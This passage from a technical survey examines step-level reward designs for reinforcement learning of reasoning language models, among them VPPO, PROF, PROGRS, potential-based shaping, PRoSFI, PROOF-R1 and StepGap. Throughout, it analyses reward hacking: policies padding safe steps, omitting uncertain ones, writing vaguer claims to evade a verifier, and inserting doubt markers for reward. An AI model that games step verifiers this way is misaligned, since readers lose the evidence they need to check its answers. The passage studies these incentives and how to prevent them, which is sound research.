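Within 50 updates, the average position of the first mistake in *Cliff*'s runs moved to about halfway through wrong rollouts, then stabilised. *Cliff* interprets this as better reasoning, but padding or skipped steps would also move the first mistake later. The judge's instructions mention "unjustified leaps a correct proof could not make", but they also tell the judge to accept a step when in doubt.

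In the earlier group of four wrong rollouts from the five-step example, two miscopy the ratio, one copies it correctly and one skips it. If all lines are equally long, α = 0.5 and the whole prefix receives credit, VPPO gives correct lines an advantage of 0.23 and the rest −0.27.

The rollout that computes the ratio correctly now receives as much credit at the third line as the one that skips it, whereas under the prefix fraction it received less than a third as much. But the credits for the three attempts to write the step still sum to −0.31, while skipping it gets +0.23. The penalty also falls on x/(3x − 7) =, the text that right and wrong attempts share, so the policy learns to attempt the step less often. The update still makes 2/5 more probable than 1/2 once the policy has written that text, so the policy does the step better when it attempts it.

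Groups in which every chain ends in a wrong answer make the ratio step look less reliable than it is. The policy gets the ratio right 60% of the time, but most of those chains go on to solve the problem, so they never appear in these groups. Among full chains that start correctly and end in a wrong answer, only 13% contain the right ratio.

*Cliff* makes no update for this group. If one of the miscopying rollouts had solved the problem, the advantages at the third line would be 1.46 for the right answer, −0.85 for the remaining miscopied ratio, and −0.27 for both the correct ratio in the failed rollout and the omission. GRPO with an outcome reward would give all three wrong rollouts an advantage of −0.58. *Cliff* would still discourage the omission, but only about half as much as GRPO, and much less than it would discourage the miscopied ratio.

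The next table shows the expected credit, averaged over many rollouts, for what the policy writes after getting the first two lines right. A right answer is worth 1. The last column shows how often a chain that skips the third line must still succeed for skipping to earn more credit than attempting it, if the verifier accepts the line after the gap 95% of the time.

| Design | Write the step | Merge it with the next | Add a safe line first | Success needed after skipping |
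|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 54% |
| VPPO, whole prefix | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 19% |
| VPPO, without the prefix's last line | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 56% |
| Lowest step score | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 54% |

The policy solves this problem about half the time, so a correct prefix is worth about as much in *Cliff* as in VPPO. The second row therefore roughly describes both.

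Merging steps no longer raises the expected reward, because these designs do not divide by the number of steps. Padding still raises it when the whole prefix earns credit, since a safe line adds credit before the policy attempts the uncertain step. An unnoticed omission can also raise it, even if the chance of a right answer from this point falls from 54% to just above 19%, because the line after the gap earns credit even when the answer is wrong.

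Withholding credit from the prefix's last line removes most of the incentives to pad and to skip, but only if the padding or the skipped passage is short. With two safe lines before the uncertain step, the first is again worth 0.77.

Scoring a chain by its lowest step score does not reward padding or merging steps. For this design, success in the last column means that the PRM accepts all the remaining lines, whether or not the answer is right. If the policy does a hidden step only as reliably as it would do the written one, omitting the step cannot raise this score unless the PRM accepts wrong lines. If the policy writes the next line just as reliably without the ratio, the PRM has to catch 40% of gaps to remove the incentive to omit it, compared with 48% under the prefix fraction. The judges in Madiraju's test caught at most 22%.

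PRMs that give graded scores add another incentive to skip steps. Suppose a chain's reward is its lowest step score. Every step is correct, but the PRM gives the third 0.6 and the others 0.9. The full chain earns 0.6, but leaving out the third step earns 0.9 if the gap doesn't lower the other scores. The policy can therefore be rewarded for omitting a correct step because the PRM was less confident about it.

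## Making step rewards depend on the final answer

VPPO rewards correct steps even when a chain ends in a wrong answer, so a policy can still get reward by skipping a step it might get wrong. In other designs, whether the step scores count depends on the final answer.

### Four rules and two bad chains

Let r be the outcome reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let s be a score for the steps, such as their average PRM score. Researchers combine the two in four ways:

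- **Adding:** the reward is r + λs, where λ is a weight.
- **Gating:** the reward is r × s or r × (1 + λs), so the steps earn nothing if the answer is wrong.
- **Filtering:** the reward is r, and s decides which rollouts the algorithm trains on.
- **Potential-based shaping:** each step earns the change in a number attached to the prefix, called its potential. Over a finished chain the changes cancel, which leaves r.

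The group of chains below tests these rules on the fraction problem. It includes two bad chains, one that skips steps to reach the right answer and one that writes safe steps before skipping to a wrong answer. The PRM scores the ratio step lower than the others, even when that step is correct. It gives 0.2 to a wrong step and every step after it, and it doesn't penalize missing steps.

| Chain | Answer | Step scores | Average |
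|---|---|---|---|
| Full derivation | Right | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.84 |
| Two lines, then a leap to x = 14 | Right | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Four safe lines, then a leap to x = 12 | Wrong | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.76 |
| Attempt that miscopies the ratio | Wrong | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.48 |

GRPO then gives these advantages:

| Rule | Full derivation | Leap to right answer | Leap to wrong answer | Miscopied ratio |
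|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Adding, λ = 1 | 0.94 | 1.03 | −0.77 | −1.21 |
| Gating, r × s | 0.93 | 1.07 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Filtering, one right and one wrong chain kept | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Potential-based shaping | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

When the final answer is wrong, adding the step and answer scores penalises a chain that skips the uncertain step less than one that attempts it. Gating removes that difference. But when the final answer is right, adding, gating and filtering all favour a chain that skips the step over the full derivation, because the PRM can't give a low score to a step that isn't written out.

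### Adding the scores

A wrong answer can earn more than a right one if the step rewards carry enough weight. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) combines the share of correct steps with the outcome, giving the steps 90%, 50% or 10% of the weight. At 90%, the evasive chain of four safe lines and a wrong leap earns 0.72, while a right answer with three of its five steps approved earns only 0.64. At 50% or less, a wrong answer can't earn more than a right one, because a right answer earns at least half the maximum and a wrong one at most half. The evasive chain still earns more than the honest attempt at every weight.

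Adding the outcome reward to step rewards has mostly given poor training results. *VeriGate* added it to every step's score at several weights and found no consistent gain. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* tried weighted sums, and also tried applying outcome rewards only to the answer's tokens and process rewards to the reasoning. Neither method gave a useful signal. ScalePRM's weighted reward led to step splitting, but PURE's mixed reward did better than either of its parts alone.

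### Paying for steps only when the answer is right

A gated reward can keep a separate payment for the answer. *StructReward* (2026), a method for problems that combine text and images, uses this formula:

reward = 0.10 × format + 0.25 × right + 0.75 × right × match × (1 + 0.15 × consistency)

The match term compares the steps with a reference, and the consistency term checks whether the last result agrees with the stated answer. If every term runs from 0 to 1, a wrong answer earns at most 0.10, while a correct, well-formatted answer earns between 0.35 and 1.21. For programming tasks, the survey by Liu and colleagues lists Posterior-GRPO, which runs the code to decide whether the reasoning earns a reward.

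*Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) proves that, under its gate, a right answer never earns less than it would from the outcome reward alone, and a wrong answer never earns more. The first guarantee requires a nonnegative bonus, so r × (1 + λs) would satisfy it, but r × s would not. Neither guarantee determines how right answers rank against each other.

Gating greatly reduces how much accuracy a policy can give up and still gain reward through omission. In the earlier example, with the prefix fraction added at full weight, omission raised the expected reward as long as the chance of a right answer, initially 49%, stayed above 29%. With r × s and the scores in the table, that chance has to stay above 46%.

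However, gating creates a new incentive in groups where every answer is right, which get no update from the outcome reward. If three chains derive the answer in full and one skips to it, r × s gives the chain that skips an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. The outcome reward gives the same advantages when one answer is right and three are wrong.

Much therefore depends on how the verifier scores right answers. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, used a language model that sees a reference solution and marks each chain 0, 0.5 or 1. Its instructions deduct marks for omitted details and give 0 for severe omissions. PAPO calculates two advantages and adds them:

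- the usual GRPO advantage from the outcome reward, over the whole group;
- an advantage from the marks, normalised over the right answers only and set to zero for wrong ones.

If the judge gives the full derivation 1 and the leap to the right answer 0.5, their total advantages are 2 and 0, so PAPO stops reinforcing the leap. Multiplying the mark by the outcome would still give the leap an advantage of 0.30. But PAPO magnifies the judge's mistakes, because it turns any difference in marks between two right answers into +1 and −1. If the judge misses the gap in the leap and takes half a mark off the derivation for a trivial slip, the leap gets a total advantage of 2 and the derivation gets 0.

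On a set of olympiad problems, a 7-billion-parameter policy scored 51.3% with PAPO, 46.3% with the outcome reward and 46.7% with the product. Normalising the marks over all the answers gave 49.6%. Tan and colleagues say the product gives almost no signal when all answers are right and have similar marks. But by their formulas, the product and PAPO give identical advantages in such groups, so the difference in their scores must come from groups with both right and wrong answers.

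The content of the marks matters too. When Tan and colleagues replaced them with random numbers, accuracy ended at 37.4%, below the outcome reward's 43.0% at the same point. When the marks were the whole reward, accuracy fell to 2.4%. On one hard number theory problem, all three responses sampled from the policy trained on the marks alone began with relevant work, then drifted into the same unrelated vector exercise and gave that exercise's answer.

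A stricter version of the judge's instructions gives 0.75 for skipped algebra that any reader could fill in and 0.5 for an important step asserted without justification. Using these instructions with a larger judge raised accuracy to 54.7%. Tan and colleagues changed both at once, so the gain may not come from the finer scoring of omissions.

### PROF: using step scores as a filter

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the PRM's scores to choose which rollouts to train on, not to calculate the reward. Its method, PROF, samples eight rollouts per problem and trains on four. It ranks the right and wrong rollouts separately by average step score, then keeps the right ones with the highest averages and the wrong ones with the lowest. It removes more from the larger group, so that the four are split as evenly as possible between right and wrong.

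PROF also subtracts 10 from the average step score of any chain with only one step or with 30 or more. This penalty is larger than any possible step score, so PROF discards correct chains of these lengths first. For wrong chains the formula reverses the sign, so PROF keeps them and training makes them less probable. The rule prevents the collapse into a single step seen in the ScalePRM experiments, but it doesn't penalize a chain that skips to the answer in three lines.

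The table shows average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. The blended reward adds the average step score to the outcome with a weight of 0.8.

| Policy | Before training | GRPO | Blended reward | PROF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.5 | 37.2 | 35.3 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.4 | 49.9 | 47.3 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.6 | 23.6 | 15.7 | 23.9 |

Most of PROF's gain over GRPO came from how it ranked rollouts. PROF also sampled twice as many rollouts as GRPO, which could explain part of the gain, but keeping four rollouts at random, with the same balance of correct and incorrect ones, did only slightly better than GRPO. Under the blended reward, responses grew steadily longer and more repetitive while entropy fell towards zero.

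In the Llama results, using the filter to rank only the right rollouts raised accuracy to 25.4%, while using it to rank only the wrong ones lowered accuracy to 22.7%. In the test group, ranking the wrong rollouts removes the evasive chain from training because its step scores are high, so GRPO can't penalise it. Ye and colleagues recommend ranking only the right rollouts when the PRM is unreliable.

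They also compared the GRPO and PROF policies' solutions to MATH-500 problems that both had solved. PROF's solutions had more steps, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, instructed to prefer solutions that skip nothing, chose them significantly more often. Ye and colleagues conclude that PROF turns complicated reasoning that skips steps into detailed steps that are easy to verify.

In one of their examples, the policy has to add up all the divisors of 284 except 284 itself, then do the same for the total. The GRPO policy listed the divisors of each number and added them, getting 220 and then 284, but didn't show how it found the divisors. The PROF policy tested small divisors and showed the divisions. The blended policy tested candidates at length and proposed to check every number from 1 to 219. In another example, the GRPO policy skipped detailed deductions and made rounding errors, while the blended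 policy wrote long-winded steps and miscalculated a power.

The extra steps were not just an effect of favouring longer chains. When Ye and colleagues ranked rollouts by number of steps instead, the step count rose sharply and then suddenly dropped, and the 7-billion-parameter policy's accuracy was 47.6%, compared with 51.7% for PROF. Fresh continuations from intermediate points in PROF's solutions also reached the right answer more often than those from GRPO's solutions.

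This is the best evidence that step scores can make right answers more explicit, contrary to what the test group predicts. But splitting safe steps also raises the number of steps and their average score, so the result does not show that the policy kept its uncertain steps. A filter can also do harm, as a comparison in the next paper shows.

### Step scores for wrong answers

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, tested a filter that discards chains with unstable step scores. It reached 63.0% on MATH-500, compared with 74.1% for their own method, PROGRS. Both used four rollouts per problem. Unlike PROF, the filter does not rank right and wrong chains separately.

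PROGRS adds a step score to the outcome advantage. For wrong answers, it first subtracts the average step score of all the wrong answers in the group, a correction called centring. In the paper's example, a fluent but wrong solution scored 0.736 and the wrong answers averaged 0.643, so it received a bonus of only 0.093. With eight rollouts, PROGRS reached 74.92% on MATH-500. Without centring it reached 67.78%, slightly below the 68.40% from outcomes alone.

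Centring subtracts a constant from the wrong rollouts alone. This changes the expected update by removing a term that makes wrong answers as a class more probable, which is probably why centring helps so much. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that it leaves the expected update unchanged and only reduces noise, but that would be true if they subtracted the constant from every rollout.

PROGRS also penalises chains whose step scores fluctuate within windows of three steps, which can discourage a correct but uncertain step. In the test group, the penalty lowers the full derivation's score from 0.85 to 0.78 because a step in the middle scored 0.6, while the chain that skips to the right answer keeps its 0.90. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues found that the penalty raised accuracy, but they did not measure how often the model skipped steps.

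*VeriGate* uses the opposite gate from PAPO. It uses the outcome reward whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers, and the PRM only when all are wrong, as SGPO does. Each step then receives the sum of the PRM's scores from that step to the end, normalised over all steps in the group. Removing the gate and using the PRM throughout lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's score from 41.6% to 34.0% on MATH-500 and from 27.7% to 7.2% on an American competition.

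In the full test group, *VeriGate* penalises the leap to the wrong answer as heavily as any other wrong answer. But if the group contains only the two wrong chains, the third line of the evasive chain gets an advantage of 0.42, while the attempt at the ratio gets −0.77. PROGRS also favours the evasive chain in this smaller group, because centring preserves the order of the wrong answers. Both designs therefore still give the policy an incentive to avoid uncertain steps on problems it cannot yet solve.

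*VeriGate* proves that its advantages stay the same if the summed scores of all steps in a group shift by the same amount or scale by the same factor. This does not rule out every stylistic trick for raising scores, because the sums may shift unevenly. Raising each step score by 0.1, for example, adds 0.5 to the sum at the first step of a five-step chain but only 0.1 at the last.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

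Potential-based shaping comes from a 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. As *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) states it, the best policy stays the same if the added reward for moving from one state to the next has the form

added reward = γ × potential of the next state − potential of the current state

Here γ is the discount, which is 1 when later rewards count as much as earlier ones. For a language model, a state is the problem plus the text so far.

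Kim and Yun describe a potential suited to step rewards, which rises along a correct prefix and collapses at the first error. If each correct line raised it by 0.2, four correct lines would earn 0.8 and an error on the fifth would subtract 0.8, so the policy would gain nothing by delaying its mistake. This ideal potential depends on the true chance of success from each point, which nobody knows, so Kim and Yun treat it as a guide and claim no guarantee for their own rewards.

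The cancellation also requires every finished chain for a problem to have the same final potential. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) claims that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in a GRPO version where the shaping terms add up to a bonus for the finished response. If that bonus differs between correct responses, it favours some of them over others, as an ordinary added score would.

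*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to convert existing PRM scores into safe ones. The simpler, GRM, subtracts the chain's average step score from each step score. The adjusted scores add up to zero, so with γ = 1 every finished chain's total reward equals its outcome reward. Adding, splitting or leaving out steps cannot change that total unless it changes the answer.

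The other method, ADOPS, changes the scores only where they would alter the best policy. It compares a chain's step rewards with a benchmark, the highest PRM reward obtainable from the current point. If the chain's answer is right, ADOPS raises step rewards that fall short of the benchmark to that level. If the answer is wrong, it lowers them until their total is less than the benchmark plus the 1 given for a right answer. The proof relies on the fact that, in written chains, each new line fully determines the next state and the algorithm has the whole chain before it assigns rewards.

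Forbes and colleagues checked both methods on the VersaPRM data, which has about 84,000 labelled chains for 5,750 questions. Each line in a chain is labelled 1 or −1. For each question, they found the highest total of labels and outcome, then counted two kinds of failure as shares of all chains.

| Step reward | Wrong answer with the highest total | Right answer below the highest total |
|---|---|---|
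| Original labels | 3.2% | 44.8% |
| Delta, from Gao and colleagues | 13.5% | 0.6% |
| GRM | 0% | 0% |
| ADOPS | 0% | 0% |

The 44.8% figure counts a right answer as a failure even if the chain that beats it is also right and only longer, so the 3.2% is the clearer sign of an incentive to sacrifice accuracy. The zeros for GRM follow from its algebra. Forbes and colleagues analysed existing chains and trained no policy, so their experiment shows that the incentive exists in real labels and that the corrections remove it, but not what a policy would learn.

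GRM's guarantee has a drawback in GRPO. If the algorithm gives each rollout one total reward, the corrected scores have no effect, and an all-wrong group again produces no update. If it instead credits each step with the rewards from that step onwards, the scores can help, but the guarantee may no longer hold. In the full derivation, GRM changes the step scores to 0.06, 0.06, −0.24, 0.06 and 0.06. The ratio step, which is third, would then receive 1 − 0.12 = 0.88, while leaping to the right answer at that point would receive 1. The first two steps' scores add up to the missing 0.12, but they come before the policy chooses between deriving and leaping.

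### Does a right answer make omission harmless?

There is a good case that skipping steps is acceptable when the final answer is correct, because the answer did not depend on writing those steps down. The outcome reward discourages omissions that reduce accuracy, and shorter solutions take less compute to produce. GRPO's solution to the divisor problem fits this view, since a reader can easily check both lists. Models trained to skip steps also kept their accuracy when researchers accepted only shortened solutions with correct answers.

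But a policy can reach a right answer without a sound argument, as the Miracle Steps showed. Ye and colleagues give the example of four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, one of them counterfeit. The solution weighs the two lightest against the two heaviest, which gives no useful information, yet it still reaches the right minimum of two weighings. On 500 training problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found flawed reasoning in 30.1% of the right answers that PROF discarded. An outcome reward reinforces such reasoning when it leads to a right answer, and the policy may then use it on problems where it fails.

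The argument also depends on knowing the correct answer. Training problems come with reference answers, but people who use the model often have none and must judge its answer by the steps. If the model skips a step, they lose evidence they need, even if the same skip was harmless during training.

A proof problem states the conclusion in the question, so a chain of reasoning can end with the correct line even if it goes straight there from the second step. A gate on step rewards that checks only the final line will pass that chain, so the step verifier has to detect the missing steps.

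## Requiring every step to be justified, and paying for admitted uncertainty

Some reward designs penalize a missing step, either by counting it as an error or by rejecting later steps that depend on it. Others penalize the policy less for admitting doubt about a step than for being wrong without warning.

### Dividing by the number of required steps

Leaving out a step raises the prefix fraction partly because it shortens the chain. An obvious remedy is to divide by the number of steps the problem requires, which is fixed. The table shows an original calculation for the five-step example, with the same acceptance probabilities as before and a reward that always divides by five.

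| Chain | Expected score |
|---|---|
| All five steps | 0.679 |
| Third step omitted, gap ignored | 0.705 |
| Third step omitted, gap ends the count | 0.371 |

A policy still gets more reward by skipping an uncertain step if the verifier doesn't penalize the gap, because four nearly safe steps score higher than five with a weak one in the middle. If the verifier counts the missing step as the first error, the chain gets credit only for its first two steps.

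Dividing the reward by a fixed five still helps a lot. In this example, a verifier then has to catch only 8% of gaps to remove the incentive to omit a step, compared with about 48% under the prefix fraction. If the policy does the hidden step only as reliably as the written one, omission lowers the score to 0.571 even when the verifier misses every gap.

Preventing padding requires a separate rule that only lines supplying a required step count towards the five. If any accepted line counted, adding an opening line that was certain to pass would raise the score to 0.879.

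### Listing the required steps in advance

To apply such a reward, the verifier needs a list of the steps a problem requires. For each problem, an annotator could write a short list of results that a solution must establish. The verifier would check for these results in order and stop at the first one that is wrong or missing.

This is difficult because most problems can be solved in more than one way. In the fraction problem, a policy could call the numerator 2m and the denominator 5m. The denominator is 7 less than three times the numerator, so 5m = 6m − 7, which gives m = 7 and a numerator of 14. This argument is complete, but it contains only the last of the five results in the original solution. A literal comparison would give it no credit, and training would push the policy away from a good method.

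A looser skeleton could require only that the solution use the ratio and the relation between numerator and denominator. It would accept both solutions, but it would also allow the policy to skip more steps. The rubric reward for complete solutions took this looser approach, while StructReward multiplies its reward for steps by how well they match a reference.

### Steps that name their premises

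A policy can instead state what each step depends on, so that nobody has to list the steps in advance. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* does this with a method called PRoSFI. The policy first reasons in ordinary language, then writes a structured list of steps. Each entry gives a conclusion in formal logic, the rule used, and at most four premises or earlier steps that the conclusion depends on. An automated prover then checks whether each conclusion follows from the premises and steps cited for it.

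A simplified version of one of the paper's problems shows what happens when a step is missing. It has three premises:

1. If Hattie stands up for her principles, she gains community respect.
2. Hattie has moral courage.
3. Everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles.

The full proof has two steps. Premises 2 and 3 imply that Hattie stands up for her principles, and this result and premise 1 imply that she gains respect. If the policy deletes the first step, the prover's verdict on the remaining one depends on what it cites:

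| What the remaining step cites | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Premise 1 and the deleted step | Rejected, because the cited step does not exist |
| Premise 1 alone | Rejected, because Hattie might neither stand up for her principles nor gain respect |
| Premises 1, 2 and 3 | Accepted, because together they imply the conclusion |

The policy can therefore drop a step only if the statements it cites still prove the conclusion. In the last row, the prover derives the intermediate result itself. The limit of four citations restricts how much such a step can skip, but this entire proof needs no more than four.

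PRoSFI gives a reward of 1 for a right answer with every step verified, 0.3 for a right answer with any unverified step, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the correct format, and 0 otherwise. This scheme slightly favours the shorter proof. If the policy writes each step correctly 95% of the time, both steps of the full proof pass 90% of the time, while the single larger step of the shorter proof passes 95% of the time.

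The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 769 logic problems from ProverQA. They compared PRoSFI with an outcome reward and with a version that required the model to write complete Lean proofs. GPT-OSS-120B judged whether the reasoning in ordinary language was sound. The extra set contains harder problems that the researchers generated separately.

| Training | Right answers, hard set | Right and sound, hard set | Right answers, extra set | Right and sound, extra set |
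|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 91.31% | 21.97% | 86.96% | 11.87% |
| Complete Lean proofs | 92.29% | 33.11% | 83.15% | 10.45% |
| PRoSFI | 92.97% | 76.07% | 91.94% | 56.10% |

The outcome reward produced nearly as many right answers on the hard set, but most of them relied on flawed reasoning. PRoSFI's gain in soundness is large enough that a fair amount of error by the judge would not erase it, although the researchers checked only 20 of the judge's verdicts by hand, finding them accurate or slightly too strict.

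The prover checks only the structured list, not the ordinary-language reasoning before it, so a policy can skip a step in the text that people read and still earn the full reward. PRoSFI gives a wrong answer a reward of 0.1 whatever its steps look like. This gives the policy no reason to write evasive chains that end in wrong answers, but it also means the reward doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones when every answer is wrong.

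### Accepting a step before others can use it

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, go further with a method called PROOF-R1. The prover goes through the steps in order and keeps a record of accepted conclusions. Each step can cite only the original premises and the conclusions already in that record, so rejecting a step also invalidates every step that relies on it. Later steps that don't rely on it still count, whereas a strict first-error rule would ignore them.

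In one of their problems, a man named Jayceon either has raw talent or is dedicated, but not both. He has no raw talent, so he must be dedicated. Before training, the model concluded that he was not dedicated, then used this to give a wrong answer in the next step. The prover rejected the first step because it did not follow, and the second because it cited a conclusion the prover had not accepted.

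Each step receives one of four scores:

- 0 if it has the wrong format;
- 0.1 if its conclusion does not follow from what it cites;
- 0.3 if the conclusion follows but does not fit the named rule, repeats an earlier statement or is true by definition;
- 1 if it passes every check.

The method subtracts from this score a running average for steps that use the same rule of logic, which makes the policy less likely to avoid difficult kinds of step. Suppose a step follows logically 60% of the time, scoring 1 when it does and 0.1 when it doesn't. Its average score is 0.64. If that is typical for its rule, the expected advantage of attempting the step is zero. If all rules shared an average of 0.9, the expected advantage would be −0.26, and the policy would learn to avoid the step.

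The protection is incomplete because the method keeps each average between 0.3 and 0.7. A rule that almost always succeeds can therefore still earn up to 0.3 per step, which encourages extra easy steps. But Zhang and colleagues found no large increase in response length. One model's responses averaged 355 tokens after PROOF-R1, almost the same as before training, compared with 836 after GRPO with an outcome reward.

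PROOF-R1 also traces the citations backwards from the answer and gives credit for the answer only to the steps it depends on. The next table shows the results on hard ProverQA problems with either part of the method removed.

| Policy | Version | Right answers | Steps that follow | Steps that also fit their rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full method | 44.89% | 58.74% | 19.38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Without step verification | 37.86% | 40.16% | 11.65% |
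| Qwen2.5-7B | Without tracing | 41.37% | 44.18% | 16.69% |
| Qwen3-8B | Full method | 92.63% | 93.55% | 90.22% |
| Qwen3-8B | Without step verification | 90.28% | 82.52% | 57.73% |
| Qwen3-8B | Without tracing | 89.61% | 93.55% | 85.71% |

Both parts helped both models, but four fifths of the weaker model's steps still failed the rule check. The number of steps in its proofs typically differed from the number in the reference proofs by a factor of 2.9, compared with 1.4 for the stronger model. This measure doesn't distinguish too many steps from too few, so it can't show whether the policies were skipping any.

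Allowing only one rule per step is also less strict than it sounds. The published definition only requires the cited statements to imply the rule's inputs, so a step can include unwritten inferences before the rule is applied. In the trained model's proof about Jayceon, one step applies both an implication and an exclusive choice under a single rule name. The one-step proof about Hattie would also pass under this definition.

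### Lean proofs and automated tactics

Lean accepts only sound tactics, so the reward designer mainly has to decide how to treat a failed proof. Kim and Yun give each tactic in a complete proof a score of 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error get −0.05 and the rest get −0.10. They subtract the group's success rate from each score and apply the result to the tactic's first token, which usually names the command. They then add the ordinary outcome advantage to every token.

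A correct prefix in a failed proof therefore gets a smaller penalty rather than a bonus. In a group without a complete proof, every token before the error becomes less probable, and tokens from the error onwards get twice the penalty. Padding earns no reward under this rule. The policy has a weak incentive to write fewer tactics, but average proof length stayed stable in the experiments.

The time limit creates another odd incentive. A proof that takes more than 15 seconds to check scores 0 on every tactic, so in a group without a complete proof, a slow attempt does better than one that fails quickly.

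The table shows the share of theorems that one 7-billion-parameter model proved within 64 attempts. MiniF2F contains competition problems and ProofNet contains undergraduate mathematics.

| Training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Outcome reward only | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Tactic scores only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% |
| Both, without the first-error rule | 58.2% | 18.3% |
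| Both, with equal penalties before and after the error | 58.7% | 18.1% |

The full method did best on MiniF2F and made no difference on ProofNet. Most gaps between versions are about one point, with standard deviations of up to 0.8, so no single comparison is strong evidence for the first-error rule.

One failed proof looks much like what a prefix reward might encourage. The problem was to find which functions satisfy a certain equation. The trained model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, simplified the results, and called omega, a tactic for linear arithmetic with whole numbers. The proof failed there because omega couldn't handle the unknown function. The earlier steps were all valid, but none brought the proof closer to completion. Lean rejected the final step, but the unproductive steps before it could not be told apart from useful ones by their scores.

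Automated tactics allow large but valid jumps. For example, nlinarith searches for a proof of an inequality, and Lean accepts the step only if the search succeeds. The policy can then leave out whatever the tactic can fill in. The proof is still correct, but a person who reads it may learn very little about why the theorem holds.

Kim and Yun did not measure how large the policy's steps were. In one inequality problem, the original model called nlinarith too early and failed, while the trained model first established intermediate facts and succeeded. Kim and Yun describe such examples as anecdotal. Developers who want smaller steps could forbid the strongest tactics or limit what a step may cite, though this would also reject some sound proofs.

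### Rewards for repairing a gap

Formal proof is rarely possible for the many questions that require a model to look up and combine several facts. *StepGap* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) introduces a checker that compares each step with the documents the policy has retrieved. The checker uses a language model to read the documents and a smaller model to test whether one text supports another. The reward depends on the kind of gap it finds and on what the policy does next.

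| Label | Meaning | Reward for the step | Bonus for repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | The evidence supports the claim | 0.20 | None |
| Missing bridge | The evidence is relevant but does not establish the claim | −0.05 | 0.10 for a new search |
| Irrelevant evidence | The evidence concerns something else | −0.10 | 0.10 for a new search |
| Contradicted claim | The evidence conflicts with the claim | 0.05 | 0.15 for a retraction |

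The reward drops by 0.15 when the policy ignores a gap and by 0.05 when it repeats nearly the same search. If the step after a missing bridge has no gap of its own, the two steps earn 0.25 when the policy searches again and nothing when it carries on. This directly discourages the policy from passing over a missing step.

Ji and colleagues gave contradicted claims a small reward because penalising them led the policy to write vaguer claims that were harder to check. Over 200 updates with the penalty, this vagueness reduced contradictions, but the evidence also supported fewer of the policy's answers. This is an observed case of a policy evading a step verifier, although it did so by making its claims vaguer rather than leaving them out.

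The rewards create incentives of their own. A false claim followed by a retraction and a sound step earns 0.40, as much as two sound steps. The checker recognises retractions partly by phrases such as "wait" and "I was wrong", which a policy could learn to insert. Ji and colleagues did not see this in their 200-update runs. The rewards are also summed without dividing by length, so five steps without gaps earn as much as a right answer.

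The next table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over three training runs.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 32.1 | 28.1 |
| Answer, plus 0.2 for each step without a gap | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| Answer, plus rewards by type of gap | 34.2 | 28.3 |
| Answer, plus rewards by type of gap and for repair | 35.4 | 25.4 |

Paying for repair helped Qwen and harmed Llama. Ji and colleagues had tuned the amounts on Qwen and suspect that Llama needs different ones.

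The checker is also weak. On 181 human-labelled steps, its F1 score was 72.0, while flagging every step would have scored at least 73. Its balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on steps with gaps and steps without them, was 60.6%, compared with 50% for chance. The sample contained only nine missing bridges, the category closest to omission.

### Paying for admitted doubt

A policy that skips an uncertain step avoids the risk of being wrong. A reward for admitting doubt offers it another way to reduce that risk. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to write a special marker whenever it was unsure of a fact while reasoning. The reward has four values:

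| Final answer | With a marker | Without a marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Wrong | 0 | −2.0 |

If the answer is right with probability p, a response with a marker earns 3.5p on average and one without earns 7p − 2. Adding a marker therefore increases the expected reward whenever p is below about 57%. An additional penalty starts only at the third marker, so a policy could put one in every response to a hard set of questions without incurring it. At the trained model's average accuracy of 28.5%, marking every response would earn 1.0 on average, compared with about zero for marking none.

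The policy did not go that far. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%, so about two fifths still had no warning. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but probably because the share of responses with the required answer line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%. Among responses with that line, accuracy would have been roughly 30% before training and 29% after.

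The marker's reward depends on the final answer, not on whether the marked step was the doubtful one. A policy could leave out the step it was unsure of, mark a different step and receive the same reward.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to state its confidence in the final answer as a number c between 0 and 1. The reward was 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability q, the expected reward is 2cq − c², which is highest when c equals q. The policy therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right. If it always states a confidence of 0, its reward is always 0.

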